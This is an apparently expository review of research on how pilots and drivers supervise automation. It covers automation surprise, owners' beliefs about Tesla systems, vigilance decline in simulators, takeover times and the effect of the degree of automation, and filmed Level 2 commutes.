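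De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same questionnaires to compare two explanations of automation surprise. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute it to complacency, in which pilots trust a reliable system too much, stop checking it and miss the signs that something is wrong. In Rankin, Woltjer and Field's explanation, pilots make sense of events by fitting what they see into their current idea of the situation, and they revise that idea only when the mismatch becomes too large.

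De Boer and Dekker drew three contrasting predictions from the complacency and sense-making accounts of surprise. If complacency is to blame, a surprise should sharply reduce the pilot's trust, an alarm or a colleague should often reveal the problem, and the cause should be too much trust or poor situation awareness. If sense-making is the better account, trust need not fall, pilots should often discover the problem themselves, and the main cause should be lack of knowledge about the automation.

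Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said their trust had not changed, and 9% reported a fall beyond the midpoint of the scale. When asked who or what had discovered the problem, 89% said they had noticed it themselves. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sense-making account fitted better on all three counts.

The evidence on discovery is weaker than it looks. The questionnaire asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", so it missed any case where the pilot noticed nothing. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that people may also wrongly remember making the discovery themselves.

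De Boer and Dekker's percentages for causes don't all use the same total. The 180 pilots could each tick several causes, and they ticked 315 altogether. The most common, system malfunction, came up in 63% of the events. The paper gives lack of knowledge as 19% and too much trust as only 12%, but the 12% is 38 mentions out of 315 causes. Those 38 mentions are 21% of the 180 events. If the 19% is also a share of events, pilots blamed too much trust about as often as lack of knowledge. On a separate question about surprises in general, the two causes scored 2.9 and 3.1 on a six-point scale. Self-report is also a poor way to detect complacency, because people who have stopped checking a system may not know it.

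The high figure for malfunctions is harder to interpret. De Boer and Dekker argue that certified aircraft systems seldom break, so most of the pilots who reported malfunctions had probably misunderstood automation that was working as designed. If so, well over half the pilots in the survey had a gap in their mental model that they mistook for a malfunction. But nobody checked the individual aircraft to confirm this.

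In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) examined incident reports that airline crews had filed in 2012 with the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. They found 234 in which the automation had surprised the crew, and could identify what triggered the surprise in 213. A technical system was apparently responsible in 24% of those, and pilots' errors in operating the automation in 66%. This lends some support to De Boer and Dekker's reading, though Trippe and Mauro also had to rely on pilots' accounts and could rarely confirm that a suspect component had failed.

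The errors usually had a trigger outside the cockpit. In about half of the cases that began with a pilot's action, the crew were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in another fifth they were dealing with equipment trouble. More than half of all surprises happened during arrival and approach, when controllers ask for many changes and crews have little time to enter them.

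In 64% of cases in the incident reports, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed the surprise. When the aircraft had strayed from its course, a controller noticed before the pilots did 63% of the time, but no pilot in the Dutch survey said air traffic control had discovered the surprise. Pilots may be more likely to file a report when a controller has seen their mistake, so the true share is probably between zero and 63%.

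### Asking pilots to explain

Giving people a problem and marking their answers is one way around the limits of self-assessment. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe described five events to airline pilots and asked what had caused each. The automation was working properly in all five. All 178 pilots who gave usable answers were asked about the takeoff event, and 89 were asked about each of the other four.

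| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that leads to the runway, after a sharp turn | It met the beam too steeply, too fast or too close in to turn in time | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | It had begun to capture the previous altitude and no longer accepted a new one | 49% |
| Flew straight on after takeoff when told to turn | The automation does not accept a turn below a certain height | 48% |
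| Kept its old heading after the pilot entered a new runway | The change left a gap in the planned route, and the computer held the last good heading | 29% |
| Missed an altitude limit on a correctly programmed descent | Its position, height and speed made the limit unreachable, by a calculation the pilot could not see | 21% |

The pilots did best on overshooting the beam, which can happen just as easily when someone flying by hand turns too late. The next two events depend on rules that have no equivalent in manual flight, and the last two depend on how the flight management computer stores and uses data. For the missed altitude limit, 61% of pilots gave no acceptable explanation. Vertical navigation had also produced the largest group of complaints in Sarter and Woods's survey about 25 years earlier.

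On average, these pilots rated their knowledge of aircraft automation between "moderate" and "large", and fewer than 5% called it small. Captains rated the flight management system as slightly more understandable than first officers did. They also averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft, compared with about 2,100 for first officers. But captains explained the events no better, and neither years of flying nor flight hours predicted performance.

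This suggests another reading of the 1993 survey, in which Sarter and Woods found that pilots with more hours were less likely to say they did not understand the system. Practice may have made those pilots comfortable with a system they could operate, rather than teaching them how it worked. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because Sarter and Woods counted hours on one type of aircraft and asked about that aircraft, whereas Mauro and colleagues counted hours in general and warned pilots that some of the events might not apply to the type they were flying. Some wrong answers may therefore reflect unfamiliar equipment. Pilots' self-perception still had some value, since those who found the flight management system more predictable explained the events better.

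Some pilots who can't explain on a written test why the aircraft kept climbing might still level it off promptly, and others might know the explanation but not think of it in a busy cockpit. Only a test in which pilots have to act, as they do in a simulator, can show whether they would respond correctly.

### What owners think the car sees

Airline pilots get weeks of training, manuals and regular checks, but the drivers whom Perry and Ammari interviewed had mostly worked out how their cars behaved by watching them. Many of their theories concerned what the car could detect. One Tesla owner thought that city streets overwhelmed the car, because it sensed every vehicle and pedestrian at once and then would not move. Another attributed poor performance in fog to sensors that rely on light. A third, whose car had braked suddenly at 75 miles an hour with traffic behind her, suspected that the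 shadows of overpasses were the cause.

A theory like this can fit everything a driver has seen and still be wrong. One man's car had swerved round a deer but driven straight through large boxes and potholes. Perry and Ammari infer that drivers like him imagined the car had a library of objects it could recognise and could not see anything else. But the deer was running and the boxes and potholes were not moving, so his experience fits equally well with a car that responds to things that move. The car would be expected to avoid a stationary deer under the first theory but not under the second.

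Drivers used their theories to decide when to switch the system on and when to take over. One kept it off in crowded tourist areas. Another did not trust it in snow because a sudden, needless stop could make the car skid. A third had seen the car follow a lane line that ran under a concrete barrier at a construction site, and concluded that he had to take the wheel at once when he saw such a line.

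Rules about where the car fails are safer to act on than rules about where it succeeds. A driver who wrongly believes that the car can't cope with snow will drive when she doesn't need to, but one who wrongly believes that it can cope with motorways may stop checking it. One interviewee said that on the motorway you could now "sing and dance and eat dinner in there", provided you held the wheel and watched the road. He also remembered driving with his hands ready to grab the wheel within a hundredth of a second, which exhausted him.

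Drivers' beliefs about handovers matter most. One owner said her car had never handed back control without a reason, and that when it disengaged it was because it lacked the right input. She may be right, but she could easily go on to assume that the car always disengages when it lacks the right input, which would rule out silent failures. In Sheridan's terms, she would then be assigning zero probability to the event she is there to catch. Another owner, by contrast, worried about handovers. She had read about Tesla's system switching off just before crashes, and said that hers "dumps me out" whenever things became slightly confusing.

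### Names, settings and updates

The name of a feature or setting is often the first thing a driver learns about it. Tesla lets drivers choose among driving styles with names such as "Chill", "Assertive" and "Mad Max". A driver supervising the car needs to know what it will do in specific situations, but these names suggest only a temperament. Perry and Ammari found that owners learned what the settings did by trial and error. One chose "Chill" to make his wife comfortable, but the way it held its speed on ramps made him seasick. Another found that "Chill" stopped completely at speed bumps, which she thought could cause a crash if the driver behind expected her only to slow down.

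A name can also lower expectations. One man whose car had the beta version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" found its handovers slightly frightening, but said he accepted the risk because the system was "still a beta". Names can also spread from one maker to another. Perry and Ammari's list of participants gives "Autopilot", Tesla's name, as the system in a Chevrolet Bolt. The mistake may have been the owner's or the researchers', but it suggests how easily the best-known name becomes a general term. A driver who thinks her Chevrolet has Autopilot may expect it to do what Teslas do. The interviews cannot show whether a different name would have led these owners to drive differently.

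Software updates can also make a driver's correct belief about the car false overnight. One interviewee's car used to jerk at the gravel road to his house. Each time, he pressed a button that sent a recording to Tesla's engineers, and eventually the behaviour improved after an update. He guessed that his recordings had helped, but the car had never shown him what it sent or what happened to it. Another interviewee spoke of "the latest bout" of sudden braking for no visible reason, as if it came and went. Perry and Ammari suggest that the bouts may follow updates, but they had no record of updates to check this against.

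The 737 pilots had a similar problem with their three versions of the flight computer, but they could at least notice it, because the computer rejected what they typed. A driver who has learned that her car handles a particular bend may get no sign that an update has changed this until she is next in the bend. Her old caution does little harm if the update improved the car, but if it made the car worse there, her experience gives her a reason to relax when she needs to be alert.

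### Why drivers cannot check their theories

The woman who blamed shadows for her car's braking could test the idea by driving under the same overpass on a cloudy day, but she would need to do it many times, with traffic behind her and no software update between drives. The car's logs might settle the matter sooner. She could get them because California law gives residents a right to their data, though she had never looked at them before Perry and Ammari asked. She was the only interviewee who shared any Tesla logs with them, and other Tesla owners in the study could not get theirs.

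Perry and Ammari also report that no participant knew whether other drivers had encountered the same problems in the same places, but this seems overstated. Several complained of "phantom braking", a term owners share, and one had changed how she used her car after reading that Tesla blamed a crash on a driver's choice of following distance. She knew that other owners had trouble but could not find out whether their trouble had the same cause as hers. Tesla has data from the whole fleet and could presumably investigate this.

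The news story didn't help her much in choosing her own settings. Tesla had blamed the shortest following distance, but she said everyone in her area used it because other drivers cut into any larger gap. She had no figures for comparing the danger she had read about with the danger of drivers cutting in, which she faced every day.

Perry and Ammari describe many of their interviewees' theories as technically inaccurate, but they did not compare the theories with the cars' software, so some of the guesses may be right. Mauro and colleagues could mark their pilots' answers because an autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote down. For a car that runs on a learned model, there may be no agreed explanation of why it braked under the overpass. Researchers could instead ask owners to predict what their cars will do when they meet a stationary lorry or a stretch of worn lane markings, then check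 the predictions on a test track. They would have to repeat the test after every significant update.

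## Laboratory and simulator experiments on monitoring and taking over

In an experiment, unlike a survey, the researcher decides when something goes wrong and can count how many people miss it.

### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could usefully search a screen for submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth described his experiments on the problem in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). He had people watch a blank dial for two hours. Its single pointer moved one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key when it did. Each half-hour included 12 double jumps among about 1,800 ordinary steps, at intervals of 45 seconds to ten minutes.

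People missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Most of the increase had happened by the second half-hour. This decline in people's ability to detect rare events as a watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge based her half-hour limit on Mackworth's work.

The clock test measures almost nothing except detection, which is only the first part of a driver's job. After she detects a problem, she still has to interpret it and decide what to do about it. Participants in the test don't have to do either when they see a double jump.

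### Watching a simulated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, adapted the clock test to driving. For 40 minutes, 22 young adults sat in a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed. The car passed vehicles stopped at junctions, and participants had to press a button on the steering wheel whenever they saw one in a dangerous position, which the car's automation could not detect. By the end they were detecting 30% fewer hazards than at the start, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also reacted more slowly and found the task difficult and stressful.

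The same researchers then tested 60 drivers, with an average age of about 20, and varied how demanding the monitoring was. The car drove through fog at 60 mph and passed a stopped vehicle every two or four seconds, each visible for about a third of a second. Drivers had to detect the roughly one in 19 that stuck out 38 centimetres into the car's lane. When vehicles appeared every four seconds and alternated predictably between the two sides of the road, detections fell by 6% from the first ten minutes to the last. When they appeared every two seconds on unpredictable sides, detections fell by 20%. Most of the decline happened between the first and second ten minutes, even sooner than on Mackworth's clock.

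Drivers may come to detect fewer dangerous vehicles because they get worse at telling them from safe ones, or because they become less willing to press the button. In the second experiment, false alarms fell along with detections, so the drivers had become less willing to press, perhaps partly because dangerous vehicles had been about twice as common in the practice drive. But their ability to tell the two kinds of vehicle apart, measured separately, also declined, so reluctance to press does not explain the whole drop in detections.

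Researchers disagree about whether the decline happens because watching is so dull that the mind drifts, or because it is hard work that uses up attention faster than the brain can restore it. Drivers may need more to do if the first explanation is right, and less if the second is. Greenlee and his colleagues favoured the second because drivers did worse when the vehicles came faster and less predictably. This is weak evidence about the decline itself, since most tasks are harder at twice the pace. If watching exhausts attention, performance should also fall more steeply in the harder versions. On average it did, but the differences were not statistically significant.

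Findings also conflict on how demanding partial automation is. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some experiments found an unsuitable level of mental workload and others about the same level as in manual driving. Boredom may matter more in ordinary motorway driving than in Greenlee's simulator, where drivers had to inspect a new vehicle every two seconds.

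In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee said that drivers must stay alert until automation is completely reliable, and that "this research clearly shows that is not happening". The experiments show that students who were trying to stay alert got worse at it within 20 minutes. But the researchers chose how visible the hazards were and how often they appeared, so the experiments cannot measure what share of hazards car owners miss.

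To attribute the decline to automation, researchers also need a comparison with manual driving, since people who steer for 40 minutes get tired too. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) describes a 2022 study by Greenlee and colleagues that made this comparison. Drivers using partial automation gradually got worse at telling hazards from safe vehicles and raised more false alarms, while manual drivers' performance stayed steady. In 2023, Biondi and colleagues used a different detection task and also found a steeper decline under automation.

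### Where the spare attention goes

Eddine and colleagues tested whether drivers with less to do take in more of the scene or only look around more. Twenty-seven volunteers drove a simulated motorway for about ten minutes manually and ten with partial automation, passing ten billboards with company logos on each drive. Afterwards, they took an unexpected memory test. They had looked at more billboards with the automation on and recognised more of the logos, so they had been paying attention to the roadside.

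Eddine and colleagues suggest that this attention comes at the expense of supervising the car. They measured glances, memory and mental workload, but not whether drivers caught the car's errors. Drivers who have enough spare attention to look at a billboard might also have enough to notice a car about to pull out.

*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie University in Sydney that makes that hopeful reading less likely. Participants drove about six kilometres in a simulator, in automated and manual modes. Under automation, they travelled further before reacting both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and to sudden ones, such as a pedestrian who emerged from behind a sign. Six kilometres takes six minutes at 60 km/h, so drivers can become slower to react well before a long watch has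 tired them.

The same drivers rated their own situation awareness higher under automation than in manual driving. If the researchers had used only a questionnaire, they would have concluded that automation made drivers more aware. George Nasser, who led the study, thinks that drivers pay less attention as their trust grows, and that the mismatch shows they have inaccurate mental models of the automation. The results don't establish the second conclusion, because a driver may know exactly what her car can do and still overestimate how closely she is following the road.

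### Pilots in simulators

Drivers in these experiments mostly performed simple tasks with unfamiliar equipment. In the opening essay of Sarter and Woods's 1993 NASA report, Woods argued that such experiments can leave out parts of real problem solving or understate their importance. He wanted researchers to study experienced, or at least well-practised, people doing realistic tasks with their usual tools.

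For an experiment in the report, Sarter and Woods built a simulated flight around the difficulties that pilots had described in their survey and shown in training. The flight included events that would reveal what each pilot understood about the flight management system and whether he was keeping track of what it was doing. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations and had difficulty mainly in unusual ones where time was short. This fits what Sarter had seen in training and suggests that the knowledge gaps Mauro and colleagues later found with a written test can affect how pilots fly.

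For *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eye movements of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the labels that showed the automation's mode. After selecting a mode, they often failed to check that it had engaged, and they often missed mode changes that the automation made by itself. Sometimes a pilot looked at the label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

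An ordinary simulator test might not distinguish a pilot who never looks at the label from one who looks without understanding it, because both do nothing. A more noticeable label could help the first pilot, but the second needs better knowledge of the system or a label that shows what the aircraft is about to do. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens found evidence of both poor displays and gaps in understanding. Boredom is an unlikely explanation, since they had filled the hour with difficult events.

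### How long a takeover takes

Once a monitor has noticed a problem, she has to take control. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request, or from the start of the hazard if there is no request, until the driver first deliberately uses the controls. Common thresholds are turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). Some researchers instead measure until the driver puts her hands back on the wheel. That time varies little between situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex, so it reveals less about how long she needs to decide what to do.

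The largest set of results is in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no need to hurry.

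The distance a car covers during a takeover is its speed multiplied by the time:

$$d = v \times t$$

At 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, a car travels 90 metres during a three-second takeover. In the earlier example, the car should have started braking 150 metres before a stopped lorry but didn't. A driver who brakes hard three seconds after then will hit the lorry at about 27 km/h.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause than comparing separate experiments. The distances in the last column assume a speed of 108 km/h.

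| Condition | Compared with | Extra takeover time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request shown only visually | Request with sound | 1.41 s | 42 m |
| More time available | Less time available | 1.35 s | 40 m |
| Holding a phone or other device | Not holding one | 1.33 s | 40 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 s | 36 m |
| First takeover | Second takeover | 1.00 s | 30 m |
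| No request | Request | 0.58 s | 17 m |
| Other traffic | No traffic | 0.49 s | 15 m |
| Reading or watching something, hands free | No other task | 0.29 s | 9 m |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and visual requests each come from five or fewer studies. The delays also cannot be added together, because a driver holding a phone is usually looking at it too.

Age had no consistent effect. Liang and colleagues cite one experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average and younger ones took 3.61. In another they cite, which varied the traffic and whether drivers were talking on the phone, age made no significant difference.

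Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds available and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. The overall average of 2.72 seconds therefore partly reflects how much time the researchers gave drivers, and does not measure how fast people can take over.

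### Slow drivers and hasty takeovers

If a carmaker allowed only as much time as the average driver needs to take over, many other drivers would have too little. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), by two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, warns that individual takeovers could have lasted much longer than the averages, and that collisions come from the outliers. Individual takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses.

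The older readers' times in the experiment above averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If the times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, one in 20 of these readers would have needed about 7.8 seconds or more. At 108 km/h, a car travels at least 234 metres in that time, compared with 130 metres in the average time.

A driver can also take over before she understands the situation. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. This is more than twice the average takeover time, so some drivers probably start steering before they know what is around them. According to one review summarised by Zhang and colleagues, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, while according to another, ten seconds is adequate. SAE International's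 requirement of "at least several seconds" for Level 3 could be shorter or longer than these figures.

Sekadakis and Yannis found, in a meta-analysis of 51 studies summarised by NRSO, a Greek road-safety observatory, that shorter takeover times went with sharper braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. An emergency makes people both act faster and crash more, so this does not mean that reacting more slowly would make drivers safer. Having more time before the danger reduces both the haste and the crash risk, and Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) found in *It's about time!* that earlier takeover requests enabled safer responses.

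But a request can come too early. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that drivers take over better when they have more time than they need, but worse when they have far too much. A driver who sees no reason for a request may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need at that moment and add a margin. To do this, the car would have to determine correctly whether the driver was asleep, reading or watching the road, and detect the problem far enough ahead, which may not be possible when an obstacle appears suddenly.

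Some recent work on how well people drive during these transitions relies on very few participants. The US Department of Transportation's *Driving Simulation Study Recommended Tailored Human–Machine Interface Design and User Education* (2026) describes a Californian experiment with 12 participants, all in their twenties. Drivers slowed down and steered less steadily at Level 3 than at Levels 0 and 5.

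### When the car gives no warning

Only 34 of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected came from conditions without a takeover request. In a silent failure, the car makes no request, and the driver has to notice the problem herself. Chen, Wang and He (2026) explain that this can happen when the car fails to detect a hazard or plans a path that conflicts with one. In both cases, the car's behaviour may look normal from the driver's seat until it is close to the hazard.

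When researchers compared takeovers with and without a request in the same experiment, a request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster. Across experiments, the average takeover time was longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds). This difference does not show that requests slow drivers down, because experiments without requests usually tested Level 2, where drivers were supposed to be watching the road, while those with requests more often tested Level 3 and gave drivers something else to do.

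Takeover time can also be measured only for drivers who take over, so the average leaves out anyone who never notices the hazard. Takeover studies therefore cannot replace the vigilance experiments, which count the people who miss a hazard altogether. The share of errors a driver misses, *m* in the earlier formula, has to include both the errors she never notices and those she notices too late.

In the lorry example, a driver who brakes hard 2.40 seconds after the car should have started braking stops 14 metres short of the lorry. If she brakes another half-second later, she hits it. A takeover request ten seconds ahead would give her 300 metres to look up, understand the scene and slow down.

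### Danger, habit and rare failures

Researchers have to make failures far more common in a simulator than they are on the road. System B in the earlier example makes one error every 10,000 miles, so an experiment at that rate would need about 167 hours of driving at 60 mph for each error. The 60 drivers in Greenlee's second experiment met 32 or 64 hazards in 40 miles, or about one every 0.6 to 1.25 miles. People who know a hazard is due in the next few minutes are likely to look harder for it, so simulator experiments may underestimate how often drivers miss rare errors.

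Some simulator participants may concentrate less because they can't get hurt, while others may try harder because a researcher is watching, and there is no general way to tell which effect is larger. Comparisons with real cars are also difficult to interpret. Liang and colleagues analyzed 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers and found an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. But the manufacturers' test drivers were there to watch for trouble, while many simulator participants were reading or using a phone. That difference may explain the gap, rather than the use of simulators.

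Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference in takeover times between more realistic simulators and simple ones. This does not settle whether times in either kind match those on real roads, because their most realistic category combined 40 studies in moving simulators with only five in real cars.

A simulator session usually lasts an hour or two, whereas an owner may use the same feature every day for years. Participants took control one second faster the second time than the first, so an experiment that averages several takeovers in one afternoon may overestimate how quickly people would respond after months without one. Long use could also help, because owners learn where their cars tend to fail. A short experiment cannot show whether this knowledge makes up for the attention they lose as they get used to a car that rarely fails.

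### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues tested part of Endsley's automation conundrum, what happens as machines take on more of the work, in the analysis of 18 experiments behind the lumberjack effect. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A task has four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when a machine does more within one stage or takes on later stages. A blind-spot light gathers and interprets information, while a car that changes lanes by itself performs all four stages.

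They then calculated how closely performance followed the ranking. A score of 1 would mean that every increase in automation improved performance, and −1 that every increase made it worse. The average score was 0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task themselves. The average for situation awareness was −0.29. These are moderate effects, and some of the experiments found no effect. Harm was most likely when a system went from interpreting information to choosing the action.

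In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether such experiments could guide the design of complex workplaces at all. Their own nuclear simulator study compared manual work with three degrees of computer support and found that situation awareness improved as support increased. This result directly contradicts the lumberjack effect, so it matters more than a failure to find a difference would.

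Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested only whether operators knew which readings mattered in a given situation, not whether they knew what those readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position is crucial without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also did not measure how well crews performed when everything was working, so it could not test whether better routine performance came with worse performance at failure. The objection about awareness is convincing, but it leaves no good measurement of how the crews' awareness of the plant changed.

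Drivers resemble the participants in the older experiments more than they resemble reactor crews. They get little or no training in the automation, they usually work alone, and the failures they face are often in the automation itself, whereas in the nuclear study a valve failed. The lumberjack effect is therefore more likely to hold for Level 2 drivers than for expert operators. It is less useful to carmakers choosing between Level 1 and Level 2, because adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 system, already decides when to brake and does the braking. A car with it is therefore already past the boundary where Onnasch and colleagues found the harm most likely to begin.

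## Observation of drivers on real roads

Studies on real roads involve real danger and weeks of everyday use, which simulator experiments lack, but researchers cannot safely choose when the car makes an error.

*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 30 commuters around Salt Lake City borrowed cars with Level 2 features for six to eight weeks. University of Utah researchers carried out the study with funding from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity. None of the drivers had used Level 2 automation before, and all commuted by motorway for at least 40 minutes a day. Eight drove a 2017 Tesla Model S, six a 2018 Tesla Model 3, nine a 2018 Volvo XC90, six a 2018 or 2019 Nissan Rogue, and one a 2018 Cadillac CT6. The researchers tested each driver in traffic before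 and after the loan, and filmed the commutes in between.

### Responding to a buzz

For the tests, a researcher sat in the car while the participant drove two motorways, once manually and once with the automation on. Interstate 15 is straight and busy, with five lanes each way. Interstate 80 winds up into the mountains.

Each driver had a small device taped to one forearm that vibrated every three to five seconds. When drivers felt the vibration, they had to press a finger button against the steering wheel. This is the detection response task, which has an international standard. It assumes that people have limited attention, so they respond more slowly when driving takes more of it. Drivers took an average of 354 milliseconds to respond in a parked car and 450 on the road, so response times reflect the demands of driving.

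| Average response time (milliseconds) | Before the loan | After 6–8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate 15, manual | 431 | 419 |
| Interstate 15, automation on | 476 | 439 |
| Interstate 80, manual | 435 | 434 |
| Interstate 80, automation on | 483 | 479 |

Strayer and colleagues expected drivers to respond faster with the automation on, because it was supposed to reduce their workload, but drivers responded more slowly. The researchers concluded that new users may pay more attention to the road when supervising the car than when driving it themselves. After the loan, the gap between the two modes had shrunk from 45 milliseconds to 20 on the straight motorway, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that drivers had begun to relax. The gap hardly changed on the mountain road.

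These differences are small. A car at 75 mph covers only about 1.5 metres in 45 milliseconds, and the task cannot show whether braking would be delayed by the same amount. The researchers' statistics probably also overstate the certainty of the pattern. The roughly 58,000 vibrations on the road were spread over only 30 drivers, so the effective sample is closer to 30 than to 58,000. The statistical model accounted for some drivers being slower than others overall, but not for automation affecting some drivers more than others.

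Brain recordings did not show the same pattern. Theta waves at the front of the head usually strengthen with mental effort, and alpha waves further back weaken when people are visually engaged. Neither differed reliably between manual and automated driving, or between the first session and the second. Theta was clearly stronger on the road than in a parked car, so the recordings could detect large changes in effort, though they may have missed small ones.

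### Effort or inattention

A driver may be slow to respond to the vibration because she is busy watching what the car does or because she is half asleep.

Biondi and colleagues favoured the second explanation in 2023. They tested 71 drivers in a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, and divided the drives into eight successive periods. Responses slowed over time, and did so faster with the automation on. They interpreted this slowing as a vigilance decrement. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, attribute such declines to monotonous motorway driving that gives the driver too little to do.

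Lohani, Cooper and colleagues had earlier reported on 71 drivers in four Level 2 cars in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* (2021). They found no difference between manual and automated driving in heart rate, heart-rate variability or performance on the detection response task. Their sample and that of Biondi and colleagues both had 25 women and 46 men, so the two papers probably describe the same drives, in cars built no later than 2021. The results are compatible, because Biondi and colleagues also found no difference between the two modes when they averaged over the whole drive, and an average can hide a change that builds up during the drive.

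The Utah researchers had long preferred the other explanation. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, in *Drivers’ Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, treated the task as a measure of how much attention drivers invested in driving. On that view a slow response is good news. Vasta and Biondi accept that it can mean either high or low mental workload, and argue that researchers need a second measure to tell which. The two explanations predict different results:

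| Second measure | If she is working harder at supervising | If her attention has drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Theta waves | Stronger | No stronger, perhaps weaker |
| Alpha waves | Weaker | Stronger |
| Time spent looking at the road | More | Less |
| Response to the vibration on a busier road | Slower | Faster, because the road wakes her up |
| Correcting an error by the car | Sooner | Later |

The comparison between the two Utah motorways suggests that effort, rather than boredom, slowed drivers' responses. At the end of the loan, drivers with the automation on took 40 milliseconds longer to respond on the winding road than on the straight one. Boredom should have slowed them more on the straight road.

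A 2019 experiment by Stapel and colleagues, included in Vasta and Biondi's review, is harder to interpret. Sixteen people took part in sessions of about three hours. They responded more slowly with the automation on, but those who had used Level 2 before rated their workload as lower. They may have been watching harder than they realised, or they may have responded more slowly because they had relaxed.

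Both explanations could also be right at different times. A new user might supervise intently at first, tire over the next two hours, and pay less attention on each trip as the weeks pass. Relaxing would make her faster at the task but tiring would make her slower, so an experienced but tired driver could respond as quickly as an alert person driving manually. Response time alone would not distinguish them.

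A better test would stage an error on a closed track. Researchers could make the car drift out of its lane and see whether the drivers who had been slow to answer the vibration corrected it sooner or later than the others. They would have to stage some errors with the device switched off, because the task itself takes effort. Biondi, Balasingam and Ayare (2021), in *On the Cost of Detection Response Task Performance on Cognitive Load*, found that the task widened people's pupils about as much as a memory test in which they compare each item with the one two places back. Feeling a vibration every few seconds and having a researcher in the car also make the drive less like the uneventful trips that are supposed to make attention wander.

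### Filmed commutes

Nobody sat beside the drivers during the loan. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, analysed video of the same 30 people's motorway commutes. Each week they told the driver not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day. They also chose a day with similar weather when the driver could use it freely. The people who coded the video first watched it with tape over the part of the screen that showed whether the automation was on, so that knowing this could not influence what they saw in the driver's face and hands.

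Cooper and colleagues coded 297 hours of driving, 124 of them with the automation on. When drivers were free to choose, they used it more than 70% of the time, though individuals ranged from 25% to 99%. Use barely changed over the weeks, but it was lower in bad weather, at roadworks and in traffic heavy enough to slow drivers down. The researchers had encouraged drivers to use the automation whenever they felt comfortable, so other owners may use it less.

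This selectiveness affects comparisons of automated and manual driving. A driver who switches the automation off when traffic thickens will do much of her manual driving in heavy traffic, which keeps her awake and discourages her from picking up her phone. She will look more alert when driving manually even if automation has no effect on her. The no-automation days were meant to expose this problem.

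| Compared with automated driving | Signs of fatigue | Texting | Listening to the radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving by choice | Less | Less | Less |
| Manual driving on no-automation days | No clear difference | No clear difference | Less |

Cooper and colleagues found that, compared with days when drivers used no automation, the only clear increase with automation was in listening to the radio. If they had filmed only ordinary commutes, they would have concluded that automation also made people sleepier and more likely to text. The comparison is imperfect because the no-automation days include heavy traffic in which drivers would have switched the automation off. This should make automated driving look worse than it is, so the result is somewhat more reassuring. But 30 drivers are too few to rule out a modest increase in fatigue or texting, and these drivers knew that a camera was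 recording them.

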